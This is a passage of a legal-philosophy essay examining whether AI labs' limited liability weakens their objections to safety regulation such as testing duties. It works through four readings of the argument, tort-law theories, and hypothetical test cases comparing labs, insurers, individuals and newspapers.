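The majority in *Citizens United* defended corporate speech by describing corporations as "associations of citizens". Macey and Strine (2019), the latter then chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, reply in *Citizens United as Bad Corporate Law* that this description fits a partnership better. They argue that the law can limit shareholders' liability because a company is separate from its shareholders, so the company cannot also be those shareholders speaking together.

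Listwa (2021), in *Shareholder Lock in and the Corporate Soul*, finds this insightful but objects that it relies too much on what a company is in law and too little on how it works in practice. The amount of harm that would go unpaid is the practical question for safety rules, and it is the same whether lawyers say that the liability cap belongs to the lab or to its owners.

A company can also claim rights without saying that it is a group of citizens, either by appealing to the public's interest in hearing its views or by claiming a right of its own. *Should Corporations Have First Amendment Rights?* (2007) argues that companies are tools for human purposes, so their autonomy deserves respect only if it is useful to people. A lab could accept that and say its autonomy is useful because it speeds up medical research. It would then have to show that this benefit outweighs the danger, as anyone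 opposing a rule on practical grounds must.

Buccola (2016), in *Corporate Rights and Organizational Neutrality*, thinks an unstated principle explains the Supreme Court's decisions on corporate rights. The principle is that constitutional rights should neither reward nor punish people for choosing a company over a partnership or another way of working together. It counts strongly against forfeiture, under which shareholders would lose a right that partners kept, but not against a testing duty that applies to companies, partnerships and individuals alike.

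### Whether there was ever a liberty to impose the risk

The scope reading avoids disputes about who accepted what:

1. Nobody is at liberty to impose a serious risk on other people, without their consent, if he could not compensate them for the harm.
2. Releasing the model would impose such a risk.
3. So a rule that prevents the release, or makes it safe, takes away nothing that the lab was at liberty to do.

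Nozick's doubts about risks that nobody could pay for lend some support to this view, as does Pilon's duty to be able to compensate people before putting them at risk. The legal philosopher Gregory Keating offers a basis for it in tort law. In *Reasonableness and Risk*, the title of both his 2022 book and his 2025 reply to its critics, he describes strict liability as a response to a "conditional wrong". His example is a cement plant that takes every possible precaution but still pollutes its neighbors' land. Running the plant is permissible, but causing this harm without compensating the neighbors is wrong.

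Keating's principle concerns harm that has already happened. To apply it to the lab, a critic has to add that it is also wrong to take a serious risk of harm knowing that one could never pay for it. This is plausible, since a man who orders dinner knowing that his wallet is empty has done something wrong before the bill arrives. But his bill is certain to come, whereas the lab may never cause a disaster. Every driver takes a small chance of causing harm beyond her insurance, so the scope reading needs an account of how large a risk is too large, and neither Nozick nor the critics of AI companies have one.

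Other legal philosophers dispute Keating's view of tort law. Cappelletti, in *Justifying Harm-Based Strict Liability*, thinks that harming someone without repairing the harm is a moral wrong but not a legal one. That would be enough for premise 4, which is a moral claim. Papayannis (2025), in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, objects that under Keating's account of strict liability, people have a duty to pay for harm but no duty to avoid it. This objection matters more for catastrophes, because if paying were the only duty, a lab rich enough to pay for a thousand deaths could treat them as a business expense. A critic of AI companies would probably also want labs to have a duty not to cause those deaths.

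Handfield and Pisciotta defend a different theory, taken from the philosopher David McCarthy, under which people are liable for imposing a risk of harm and not only for the harm itself. If the charge for that risk equaled the expected harm, the lab would owe $1 billion a year even if the disaster never happened. With its $10 billion, it could pay that for several years, but it could never pay for the disaster. On this theory, that inability would be a weaker objection to the release, as long as the lab paid the yearly charge.

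Ordinary law is another obstacle, because it lets people impose many risks without paying for the harm. Stone (2024), in *Who are the Bearers of Tort Law's Duties?*, points out that under negligence, victims bear whatever risk remains after others have taken due care. She thinks this can be just for activities central to social and economic life, because society as a whole is responsible for them. Society must then set standards of conduct and divide the remaining burden fairly, and people who meet those standards may have no further responsibility. But whoever engages in unusually dangerous activities remains responsible for the harm.

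A defender of the lab might use Stone's account to argue that legislatures authorized its work when they capped its owners' liability. But on her account, society earns the power to excuse people by setting standards and dealing fairly with the risk that remains. A lab can't rely on that authorization while denying that society may set the standards. If legislators have capped what owners pay but have done nothing about the model's dangers or its possible victims, they have done only part of what Stone's account requires.

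### When a promise to pay damages is not enough

The lost defense reading needs the fewest moral assumptions:

1. The lab says safety rules are unnecessary because it will have to pay for any harm it does.
2. The threat of damages can replace safety rules only to the extent that the lab would actually pay.
3. The lab could pay at most 1 percent of the harm from the disaster.
4. So it cannot use this defense against rules aimed at the other 99 percent.

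A critic can make this argument without showing that the cap is a privilege, that the owners owe the public anything or that releasing the model is wrong. The economics comes from Shavell, who counted an inability to pay as a reason to regulate before harm occurs. He was comparing policies, so the part about what a company may consistently say in its own defense is a reconstruction.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks used a version of the defense when they favored existing liability law over new safety rules. The defense may be sound for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it is much less convincing for the lab's $1 trillion disaster.

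The lab can reply that it has other reasons to be careful, such as its reputation, its future profits and its managers' fear of losing their jobs. These reasons may be real, but they are a separate defense that needs its own evidence. The lab could also argue that regulators know too little to write a good rule or that the rule would delay useful research. The lost defense reading does not weaken these arguments.

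A company could also recover the defense by buying insurance. If the lab bought $15 billion of coverage, it could truthfully say that victims of a $20 billion accident would be paid in full, as long as its other creditors did not take too much of its assets.

### Five test cases

The four readings give the same result for an ordinary incorporated lab that resists a testing duty, so telling them apart requires other cases. The table shows whether each reading weakens the objection to the rule.

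| Who objects, and to what | Forfeiture | Fair exchange | Scope | Lost defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper company, to censorship | Yes | No, though it might support compulsory libel insurance | Only if it covers harm to reputation | Only the claim that libel damages are enough |
| A fully insured lab, to a testing duty | Yes | No | No | No |
| A lab whose owners accept unlimited liability, to a testing duty | No | No | Yes | Yes |
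| A penniless individual, to a ban on releasing a dangerous model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An incorporated lab, to a testing duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An incorporated lab, to a rule about its model's political opinions | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose a newspaper company with $20 million in assets might have to pay $100 million for a libel. Newspapers often argue that officials need not check articles before publication because victims can sue afterward, but this company can't promise that its victims would be paid in full. Few people would conclude that it needs a censor, because the main objection to censorship is that officials would decide what everyone else may read. But the company has no more right than a bakery to keep delivery trucks with faulty brakes on the road.

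The newspaper example shows that a claim to liberty can still hold when one of the arguments for it fails. It also shows why critics should limit the scope reading to grave harms such as death and injury. If that reading covered every harm a speaker could not pay for, a poor pamphleteer would have less freedom of speech than a billionaire.

A lab can be fully insured only if the worst harm it could do is fairly modest. Suppose its worst accident would cost $15 billion and its policy covers all of it. Its shareholders still have limited liability, but the cap no longer shifts any of this loss onto victims. Forfeiture implies that the lab has still lost its right to object because its owners accepted the cap, which is hard to believe. The other three readings lose their force when the victims can be paid. Regulators might still want the lab to run tests, since compensation cannot undo deaths,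 but they would need to defend the rule on that ground rather than by pointing to the cap.

Suppose the owners of the original lab give up limited liability. They would bear $200 million of the $1 billion in expected harm each year, including the lab's own share. The testing program that halves the risk would save them $100 million a year and cost them $150 million, so they would still refuse to pay for it. Giving up limited liability answers the complaint that they accepted a special protection, but four-fifths of the expected harm would still go uncompensated.

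The penniless individual has no company or shareholders, and if he released an equally dangerous model from his bedroom, he could pay for none of the harm. An argument that relied only on the cap would give him a stronger claim to be left alone than the lab has, even though the lab could at least pay its $10 billion. His victims would go unpaid mainly because he has no money. A supporter of fair exchange might reply that bankruptcy law gives him a kind of cap too, but his victims would be no better off if the law let them pursue him forever.

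Whether an incorporated lab's limited liability helps justify a rule depends as much on the rule as on the company. A duty to test the model for dangerous abilities directly targets harm that would go uncompensated. A rule that the model must praise the governor has no connection with that harm, so limited liability could support it only if a company forfeited its claim to liberty by accepting that protection.

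A ban on giving users instructions for making a virus is harder to classify. It restricts the model's output, but it also aims to prevent harm that the lab couldn't pay for. The arguments from fair exchange, scope and lost defense all give the ban some support, but none of them rebuts the lab's separate claim that the model's output is protected speech. A judge or legislator would have to weigh that claim against the danger, just as they would if the lab could pay for all the harm.

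### How much depends on the cap

The liability cap accounts for only about a fifth of the expected harm that the lab would not pay for, but its share grows if the disaster is smaller. If the worst harm were $200 billion, the lab could pay $10 billion and its owners could pay the other $190 billion. The whole shortfall would then be due to the cap, and accepting unlimited liability would fully restore the owners' claim that they answer for the harm they do.

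The cap on owners' liability matters most for disasters that a company could not pay for but its owners could. For much larger disasters, a critic does better to argue directly that the harm could not be compensated. That argument also applies to an individual working at home and to a government laboratory, which has no shareholders.

The argument from limited liability also applies to little beyond rules aimed at harm that companies cannot pay for. The California and Colorado laws that xAI challenged had other aims, so xAI could accept the whole argument and still bring both lawsuits.

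### Whether the claim is incoherent or only weaker

Critics sometimes want to say that a company with limited liability contradicts itself when it demands to be left alone. That is true only if it holds beliefs that cannot all be right, such as these:

1. Safety rules are unjust because the company answers for all the harm it does.
2. The company might do far more harm than it could pay for.
3. Its owners should not have to pay the difference.

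The company might say that it "answers" for harm whenever a court can order it to pay, even if it has no money. But a court order against someone who cannot pay will not replace the neighbor's burned fence. If answering for harm means paying for it, the three beliefs conflict. When the disaster is so large that the owners could not pay either, the first two conflict with or without the cap.

A company can avoid the contradiction by giving up the first belief. It might favor both limited liability and light regulation because it thinks both encourage useful research. That position is consistent, though it may be factually wrong. Pilon's position is also consistent, because he combines his defense of passive shareholders with a duty to be able to compensate. Kinsella told Carson that a company's insurance would cover the harm in almost every case, so holding managers liable too would make little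 difference. He may be right about truck accidents, but his argument is much less reassuring for AI catastrophes, because Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover.

The charge of inconsistency is stronger against owners who treat the company as separate from themselves only when it suits them. Ginsburg raised this point in her *Hobby Lobby* dissent. In some other cases, the Supreme Court has insisted that separateness has disadvantages as well as benefits. Macey and Strine cite *Domino's Pizza v. McDonald* (2006), in which the only shareholder of a small company said that Domino's had refused to deal with the company because he was Black. The Court ruled against him because a shareholder has neither rights nor liability under the company's contracts.

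Some scholars have asked whether courts have a reason to pierce the corporate veil when a company claims its owners' religious beliefs as its own. Macey and Strine mention the question without answering it. A similar question would arise if a founder said that a testing duty violated her personal freedom of research while she relied on the company's separateness to protect her fortune, but not if the company objected only in its own name.

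For most AI companies, it is therefore fairer to say that accepting limited liability weakens their claim to liberty than that it makes the claim incoherent. The more a company's case depends on a promise to pay for the harm it causes, the more limited liability can weaken it. xAI's property and speech claims don't depend on such a promise, so limited liability doesn't weaken them. A lab that asks for freedom because it will pay for its mistakes loses nearly all of that argument if it could pay for only 1 percent of its worst mistake. But if its worst accident would cost $12 billion and it had $10 billion and no other debts, it could still promise victims five-sixths of what it owed them.
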